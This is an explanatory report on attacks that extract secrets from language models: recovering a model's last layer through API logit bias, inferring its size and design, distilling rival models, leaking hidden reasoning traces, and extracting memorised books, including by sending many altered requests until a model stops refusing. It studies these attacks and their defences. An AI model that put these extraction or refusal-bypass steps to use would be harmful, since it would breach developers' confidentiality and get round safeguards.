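Calculating the weights of a model that has 100 of them takes 101 questions, however much data the owner used to train it. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 questions on average for models of this type, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. On Amazon's service, they copied a larger model, trained on handwritten digits, with 650 questions in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They had trained all of these models themselves as stand-ins for a victim's.

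Returning only the decision, such as "repay" or "default", without the probability is a partial defence. The team needed up to 100 times as many questions, but could still make copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs.

### Why a language model's last layer is exposed

This approach doesn't work on a whole language model, which may have a trillion unknown weights and many layers that aren't simple sums. The attacker also has to send tokens and can't choose numbers that would make the equations easy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of these difficulties by attacking only the last layer, which is a single multiplication.

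The earlier layers turn the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every possible next token:

scores = W × hidden vector

A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. A model may have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only a few thousand numbers in its hidden vector, so the scores can't all vary independently.

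Here is a toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. The attacker sees only the last three columns, which are the scores for three prompts:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt B, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt C, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| fish | 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| bird | 2, −1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

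Every number in column C is twice the number in column A, minus the number in column B. The scores for any fourth prompt would also be a combination of A and B, because only two hidden numbers can change. The attacker can therefore find the length of the hidden vector, known as the model's width, by counting how many lists of scores it takes before every new list is a combination of earlier ones.

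Real scores contain rounding errors, so the match is never perfect. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard way to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the data. The contributions drop sharply after the last real direction. Counting the directions before the drop gave a width within one or two of the correct value for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768 because the model made almost no use of the other 11 dimensions.

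The attacker can also rebuild the matrix, but only in an altered form. In the toy case, columns A and B side by side make a new matrix, with the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This matrix can produce every list of scores that W can. For prompt C it needs the hidden vector (2, −1) instead of (5, 0), but the attacker never sees the hidden vector and can't tell which is right. In general, the attacker obtains

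recovered matrix = W × G

where G is an unknown square matrix whose effect could be undone by anyone who knew it (an invertible transformation). More questions can't remove all the uncertainty. Carlini and colleagues proved that two transformers with different last layers can give identical answers to everything if their earlier layers differ to match.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

No major provider returned the full list of scores. OpenAI's API gave log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five most likely tokens. It also accepted a logit bias, a number that the customer could add to the score of any chosen token. Together these were enough. The attacker adds a large bias to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the token that was already the favourite. For each of the four:

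score − favourite's score = log probability − favourite's log probability − bias

About 25,000 such queries cover a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for one prompt. An attacker who wants only the width needs scores for slightly more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers, which takes far fewer queries.

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
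|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage. Finding the width took up to two million queries for ada and up to 40 million for the GPT-3.5 models.

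Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) discovered the same weakness independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty answers can only raise the measurement. Most known models of that width have about seven billion parameters, but the researchers cautioned that gpt-3.5-turbo could have many more if it used only some of them for each token.

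Carlini's team had notified the affected companies in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its API after the standard 90 days and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. After OpenAI's change, a logit bias on its API still affected which token the model chose, but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the attack didn't work on its models.

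After OpenAI's change, the attack needs more queries but is still possible. An attacker can raise the bias on a token until the model picks it, and the bias required equals the gap between that token's score and the highest score. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query before. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) have since recovered a small model's last layer using only the chosen tokens, again up to an invertible transformation. They also found that rounding errors in adding the bias can reveal the scores' actual values, whereas earlier methods found only the differences between them.

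### What stays secret

The earlier layers, which hold nearly all of the model's weights, stay secret. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, for example, the last layer has 32,000 rows of 8,192 weights, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model from its last layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for that layer. A rival that wants the model's abilities would do better to train its own model on the answers.

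The attack stops there because the earlier layers contain non-linear steps, in which doubling the input doesn't double the output, so the recovered scores are no longer plain combinations of what came before.

Even removing the uncertainty about G takes a lot of money and computing time. Most models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so all possible hidden vectors lie on a sphere. W stretches the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and an attacker who works out the exact shape of the ellipse also learns the stretching. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, worked out the ellipse for a model with one million parameters and a width of 64. They estimated that the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters.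 The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. They roughly projected that the computation would take thousands of years for the largest of these models.

Recent laboratory work goes further into the network, but under conditions that no commercial API offers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports the recovery of a complete block, the unit that a language model repeats dozens of times. The largest had about a million parameters, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1% even when the original used low-precision arithmetic. But the attacker knew the block's design, could feed in any numbers instead of tokens, and received the block's raw output. The block was also synthetic, with no other layers before or after it. The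 paper describes a November 2026 method by Lin and colleagues that handles several layers at once. In that method, the attacker sees even more of the output, and the tests used small synthetic models and extremely precise arithmetic.

The best rate in Zheng's experiments was about a quarter of a query per parameter. At that rate, calculating a trillion-parameter model's weights would take about 250 billion queries, even if its API returned everything the attacker needed. The theory is advancing quickly, but these results are still far from threatening a commercial model's weights.

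### Estimating size and design

A rival may settle for knowing how large a model is and how its developer built it, which is easier to find out than the weights. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, inferred the number format of a model's scores from a single API call. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assumed an API that accepts no logit bias and returns a log probability only for the token the model chose. They sent prompts of unusual characters, which make the next token hard to predict, and repeated each one up to a million times. Eventually many of the same tokens turned up for many of the prompts, and the team could estimate the width from those. They then timed the model's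 response to long prompts:

time to first token ≈ constant × number of layers × (prompt length)² × width + fixed delay

They worked out the constant and the delay from models whose design they knew. Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average. For models above three billion parameters, the estimated number of layers and parameter count were off by about 53%. A typical attack used 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Timing would also be less reliable against a commercial service, where the attacker doesn't know the hardware.

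Other methods need only a model's text output, so a provider can't block them by hiding scores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can recall, calibrated on 93 open-weight models. It places GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4 between 0.6 and 2.2 trillion parameters. The margin of error is a factor of about 3.2, so an estimate of one trillion could mean anything from 0.3 to 3.2 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well a model continues well-known texts, and gives only a minimum size.

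### Defences and what they cost honest users

**Withholding scores** deprives customers of a useful measure of the model's confidence. A company might use log probabilities to send doubtful answers to a human. Outsiders can also use them to check on the provider. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that patterns in the scores can reveal an unannounced model update, or a company passing off someone else's open-weight model as its own. They considered these benefits greater than the harm to providers. Providers could compromise by returning only the order of the most likely tokens. In tests on a model with 70 million parameters, *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) found that lists of roughly 370 to 16,000 tokens were long enough to identify the model but too short to expose its last layer.

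**Rounding the scores or adding noise** obscures the relationships the attack depends on. Light rounding isn't enough, since Carlini and colleagues' method worked on open-weight models running at 16-bit precision. Heavier distortion would also make the scores less useful to everyone else. An attacker can average out noise that changes each time by repeating the same query.

Restricting the logit bias is the most direct remedy, but customers use it to ban words or limit a model to a fixed set of answers. Even OpenAI's partial restriction broke some software. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user said they had been raising the scores of certain tokens to read their probabilities, which no longer worked. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would let customers ban words but not keep the finer control.

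**Rate limits** could cap the number of biased queries about any one prompt. The cap can't depend on the model's width, or it would reveal the width. Because an attacker can open many accounts, the provider would also have to track what every customer asks and count queries across all accounts. Limits on total volume are simpler and work well against the methods that use the most tokens. At a million tokens a minute, Ellis's 400 billion tokens would take about nine months, by which time the provider may have replaced the model.

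## Can a rival copy a model by training on its answers?

A company can copy some of a rival model's abilities by training its own model on the rival's answers, without learning any of the rival model's weights. Researchers call this distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers customers tools for the same purpose, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. The dispute is over companies distilling a competitor's model without permission.

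### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty code. It could proceed like this:

1. It collects thousands of pieces of faulty code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It tests the repaired code and throws away answers that don't work.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one token at a time.
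5. It gives the student new problems and strengthens whatever led to correct solutions, a process called reinforcement learning.

Step 4 measures the student's mistakes in the same way as ordinary training:

error = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token)

If the student gave that token a probability of 5%, the error is 3.0. Once training raises the probability to 50%, the error falls to 0.7. The calculation uses the teacher's text and the student's weights, but not the teacher's weights, so the student can be much smaller than the teacher or have a different design.

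Egress limits, encryption and guarded chips don't prevent distillation, because the developer sells the answers that a rival trains on. A rival can also use the teacher model in ways that need little text. CNAS lists writing new practice problems, cleaning training data and grading the student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, where a grade may be a single number.

### What Anthropic reported

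In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Evidence linking the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised timing, request data traced to particular researchers |
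| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools | Request data, shared infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. The pattern was visible only across accounts, where variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

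Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. The resellers mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests, and Anthropic didn't explain how it separated them when counting exchanges. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argued that the campaigns justified those limits. Still, request data traced to named employees is strong evidence if Anthropic read it correctly, and Anthropic wrote that other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

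In September Anthropic named seven China-based developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Some operators used stolen credit cards and API keys, so LLMjacking may have provided some of their access. Some also silently passed their own customers' requests to Claude, so people who thought they were using one company's model may have had their questions sent to another company.

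### The American advisory and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, numbered AA26-251A, that accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the details for each company:

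| Company | Some of the models it allegedly distilled | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models | Training V3 and R1, with data on legal work, reasoning and agents |
| Moonshot | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 in software engineering and maths |
| Alibaba | Claude models, GPT-5 | Improving Qwen's customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini models | Training M2 |
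| StepFun | Claude models, versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4's coding and agents |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing step-by-step reasoning |

The companies allegedly reached these models through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, and aggregators, which forward requests to many different models. Some aggregators automatically obscure data about the user, according to the agencies, as quoted in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The companies also used "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that sell access for a fraction of the official price. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that when a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. StepFun allegedly pooled its employees' subscriptions and divided the work among them.

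The agencies published much more about the methods than about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct.

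The agencies also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. To support this claim, they would need to compare the distilled data with everything else the companies trained on. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

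Release dates weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the American models it allegedly distilled, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, were available. Of the models SecureWorld lists, only versions of GPT-4 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, and the rest could have helped only with later updates.

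China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

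Distillation is common, as the ministry says and the agencies had already acknowledged. The agencies objected to false accounts, evasion of geographic limits and the extraction of hidden reasoning, and the ministry doesn't answer those charges by calling the technique neutral. Its complaint that the charges lack factual grounds is stronger, because the American companies and the resellers hold the records that could settle the matter.

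### How much does a student gain?

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, had already made similar accusations in an April 2026 memo to federal agencies. He conceded in the memo that distilled models don't fully match the originals. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he wrote that they *appear* to match American models at a fraction of the cost. He added that companies relying on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results.

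The amount of text taken is only a rough measure of how much a rival gains. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost $4 million to $10 million, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS concludes that if the three companies had split the tokens from the exchanges equally, each would have received far more than that.

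DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If each company's exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek obtained one to four billion tokens, less than R1's training set, and MiniMax obtained over 100 billion.

To measure the gain directly, a researcher would have to train the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' data nor the money to do this. It reports that Epoch AI made limited measurements on public models and found meaningful improvements on particular tests. CNAS also argues that competitive companies wouldn't put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help, which is reasonable but is little evidence of how much it helps.

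In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) ran small experiments training open-weight models on maths problems. Reinforcement learning alone almost always improved a model's accuracy more than distillation alone, but distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

The combination works because reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the student finds one:

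chance of at least one correct solution = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

A student model that solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6% chance of solving it at least once in 64. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 100, that chance becomes 47%. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation let their students solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made the students more reliable.

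These results suggest that distillation gives a rival a head start, but that the rival still needs its own computing power and skill to make good use of it. The team could test the combination only on students with up to three billion parameters, so the size of the gain for a leading model is unknown.

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible if the rival collects only useful answers, because the distilled model is then never trained on refusals. The rival can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can try to remove them.

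### Why rivals want the reasoning traces

If a model repairs a program, its final answer may contain one corrected line. Its reasoning trace may show that it considered four possible faults, ruled out three by testing them, and caught a mistake of its own. A student model trained on the trace can learn how to search for faults. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, calls traces a prime target for this reason. Developers usually hide the traces and show customers a summary.

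In October 2026 the security company Xint disclosed a way around this protection at OpenAI. The flaw involved compaction, a feature that compresses a long conversation into an encrypted item that the customer can't read. Xint recovered hidden reasoning from these items using OpenAI's older models, according to *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026). Xint found the flaw in August. OpenAI fixed it on 23 October, three days before the disclosure, and paid Xint $6,000.

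Xint showed that the traces could leak, but it did not train a model on them, so it did not show how much they would help a rival. OpenAI had already added protections in August, after other researchers showed that a weaker model from the same company could reveal a stronger model's encrypted reasoning. These protections did not cover compaction. To keep traces hidden, a developer has to protect every feature that stores or processes them.

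OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation to collect reasoning traces from its models, which began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing their protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering a database.

Experiments disagree about how well summarising a model's reasoning traces protects it from being copied. In November OpenAI reported training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. Students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, even after a small amount of reinforcement learning, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Javaheri and colleagues also found that exact traces were better at first, but in their maths experiments reinforcement learning closed the gap almost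 completely. This held for summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and an open-weight model.

Both results may be right, since OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and the details of a trace may matter more for security work than for maths. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to show that traces need protection, while the other study used small student models. A rival with plenty of computing power may need the exact traces less than OpenAI's experiment suggests.

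### Defences and the customers they affect

Developers have become better at hiding reasoning traces. 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that, in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker would therefore need about 500 attempts for each success instead of two. But the tests can include only attacks that OpenAI thought of, and its August protections had missed compaction.

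O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so a customer who can't read it may discover the problem only after the agent has deleted something. OpenAI's API now also drops earlier reasoning if a customer edits a previous message, which affects honest programmers who correct a conversation as they go. Hiding traces can also protect other people. Javaheri and colleagues note that showing summaries instead reportedly prevents models from revealing memorised passwords and keys.

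**Usage classifiers** look for suspicious patterns, such as many accounts sending similar prompts about one narrow skill. But a large business that automates its work may produce the same pattern as a distiller. Developers also can't see every exchange with their models. CNAS notes that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share customers' questions and answers with the companies whose models it runs. This protects honest customers' confidentiality, but may also prevent Anthropic from noticing a distillation campaign that reaches Claude through Amazon.

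After its February findings, Anthropic tightened identity checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had often exploited. Resellers replaced banned accounts within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Checks at sign-up also don't stop someone who has stolen a genuine customer's key. The stricter checks require students and small companies to hand over more personal documents, which the developer must then protect.

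Another option is to **alter the answers** so that a student learns less from them. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered answers made students worse immediately after distillation. But after reinforcement learning, students taught at the two lower strengths had almost caught up with those taught on normal answers, and they did better than models that had not used distillation. Only the highest strength did lasting damage to students, and it also ruined the teacher's performance. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for paying customers.

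The American agencies recommend changing answers only for suspected distillers, without telling them. Secrecy makes sense because a distiller who notices the change can switch accounts. But suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a classifier catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest accounts. Only about one in 12 flagged accounts would belong to a distiller. The other 11 would belong to honest customers, who would receive worse answers without knowing it and might rely on them for medical or engineering work. The agencies want providers to tell legitimate safety researchers about such changes, but a provider can do that only if it knows who they are.

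A more open approach is to refuse requests on a dangerous subject. Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity questions stopped one attempt to copy those skills. The restrictions also inconvenience people who defend networks, but these people at least know when the model has refused.

**Marks in the answers** are meant to provide evidence of copying afterwards. One method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each point in the text, and makes the model slightly prefer one half. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 500 would come from the preferred half, and the chance of 580 or more would be less than one in a million. If a rival's model picks up the preference from training on the answers, the developer can detect it by asking that model questions and counting the tokens from the preferred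 half, without seeing its weights.

Javaheri and colleagues point out that such patterns often disappear when someone rephrases the text. The patterns also can't show how a company obtained the answers, because customers publish a great deal of AI-written text that an innocent developer could collect from public websites. They affect honest users too, by slightly restricting the model's choice of words and letting whoever holds the key recognise text that those users may have preferred to pass off as their own.

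Each of these defences examines or changes answers that honest customers also want, so Javaheri and colleagues expect checks on large groups of related requests to be more effective. Current checks probably identify most copying campaigns only after they have succeeded. Better checks would require companies to combine information about their customers, which would somewhat reduce those customers' privacy.

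### Does distillation breach confidentiality?

There is a good argument that training a rival model on another model's answers doesn't breach confidentiality. The developer deliberately sends each answer to the person who asked for it, and an honest customer could receive the same text. The rival never obtains the weights. A customer who trains a competing model on the answers may break the terms of service, but those terms restrict what the customer does with information it was allowed to have. Just Security also acknowledges that it is unsettled whether such answers can be trade secrets.

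The opposing argument concerns who received the answers. The statutory definition of confidentiality covers restrictions on access as well as disclosure. Anthropic had decided not to serve companies in China, and it says that companies there used false accounts to gain access. If so, their access was unauthorised, however ordinary the answers were.

But under this argument, gaining access by fraud is the breach, whatever the company did with the answers. If MiniMax had been allowed to buy the same 13 million answers under its own name, it would have learned just as much without unauthorised access. Someone who used a false account to ask for a recipe would have breached the restriction without reducing Anthropic's lead.

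The harm from distillation comes from the total number of answers collected. One repaired program reveals almost nothing about a model, but millions can be used to train another model to repair programs. Governments recognise a similar problem when they classify a collection of facts that are individually public. A developer would have a stronger case if it limited the total too, but most developers will sell a large customer as many answers as it will pay for. The only restriction is then the customer's promise not to use the answers to train a competing model.

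Extracting a model's hidden reasoning traces is a much clearer breach of confidentiality than distilling its ordinary answers. The developer has not authorised any customer to read the traces, so anyone who extracts them breaches confidentiality, even if they use a legitimate account and break no encryption. Distilling ordinary answers through a legitimate account is better described as a breach of contract.

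Critics also accuse the American developers of inconsistency, because these developers trained their own models on text copied from the internet, often in ways that may have violated websites' terms, and authors and publishers are suing them. After Anthropic's February report, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to an article in Just Security. The article argues in response that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that American courts can deal with American developers, and that the US government's security concerns don't depend on whether those developers behaved well.

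The false accounts are a real difference, and the security concerns may justify government action, but neither resolves the objection to copying in bulk. A newspaper that lets anyone read an article on its website may still object when a company copies its whole archive to train a competing product. If AI developers argue that millions of individually harmless answers add up to a serious loss, publishers can make the same argument about their articles.

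## What can be recovered of a model's training data and instructions?

A model's answers can let a rival copy its abilities through distillation. They can also expose particular texts from its training data, or the instructions an operator placed before the user's message. Getting a supplier's dataset files requires breaking into its servers, but anyone allowed to query the model may be able to extract some of the text.

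### How a model comes to hold its training text

Training makes each next token of the training text a little more probable. For a text that appears once among trillions of tokens, the change is usually slight, but it adds up when the text appears many times. The chance that a model writes out a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

chance of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

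If a model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, it will produce a particular 50-token passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. At 99% per token, it will produce the passage about 60% of the time.

Memorisation means that a model gives a training passage an unusually high probability, so the weights must hold information about it. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model may have memorised a text even if an attempt to extract it fails.

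A successful attempt to extract training data can also mislead, because a good model can guess a predictable phrase it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore compare training passages with similar passages from outside the training data in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). In their test on Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly supplied the next ten tokens for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for 1.8% of the others, so about a quarter of its apparent successes were probably guesses. They also tried an earlier method that searches for a prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. With it, they got Llama 2 13B to produce a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

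Researchers usually require an exact match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they call something extraction.

### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and other researchers first extracted training text from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-2. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that Carlini's team obtained personal identifiers, and found licences and code in text the model wrote without a prompt. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others told ChatGPT to repeat one word, such as "poem", forever, and it eventually printed training text instead. Their longest extract was just over 4,000 characters.

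Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, extracted far more. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book, asked for the exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the team had tried many randomly altered versions of the request. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

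| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The shares count only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. As a check, the team tried to recover text from a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and recovered none.

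Harry Potter was an extreme case. The team tried 13 books, mostly ones an open model was known to have memorised heavily, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of their safety. Newer models have since replaced all four.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. They then gave the models summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced exact passages, the longest over 460 words, even when the fine-tuning used only Haruki Murakami's novels and the test books were by other authors.

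The paper's best-known figure, that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that it counts any five-word match, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The summaries in the prompts may also have contained some of the wording. The original paper's own breakdown supports the objection to counting such short matches. In the tests across authors, the five-word measure covered 48.5% of a book on average, but only 5.6% of the covered words were in passages of 50 words or more, or about 3% of the book. By this stricter count, though, GPT-4o still reproduced 69% of *Coraline*, so reproduction of long passages is a real problem for some books.

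Liu and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B. The version without chat training reproduced a lot of book text, while the chat version reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the chat version brought most of the text back, so the chat training had hidden it without removing it from the weights.

### What appears without an attack

Most users aren't trying to extract training data. Barmina and colleagues prompted three open models with ordinary sentences and searched the full training data for the models' continuations. At most 3 in 10,000 continuations were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from the training data. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the rate was 14 to 52 in 10,000.

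In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much training text, or more, when given no prompt or one common word as they did under attack. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that appear many times in the data, and reproducing it matters little for confidentiality. None of these prompts came from real users, so the results don't measure how often a commercial chatbot leaks training text.

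Memorised text can also spoil tests of a model's ability. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI retracted the programming test SWE-bench Verified after finding that leading models could reproduce the official solutions almost word for word.

### Was a particular record in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. If a model was trained only on the records of an HIV clinic, knowing that someone's record was among them reveals a diagnosis. Authors may also want such a test to find out whether a developer used their work, where the law doesn't require the developer to describe its training data.

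Suppose an investigator measures the average probability that a model gives to the tokens of two texts. She then does the same with three reference models that never saw either text:

| Text | Model under test | Reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard privacy notice | 60% | 59%, 60%, 61% |
| Letter about a patient | 30% | 18%, 20%, 22% |

The model is more confident about the notice than about the letter, but so are the reference models, because such notices are all alike. Its confidence for the letter is 30%, five standard deviations above the reference models' average of 20%, which suggests that it was trained on the letter. Stronger tests also train some reference models on the text and check whether the model more closely resembles those or the ones trained without it.

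Researchers score a test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

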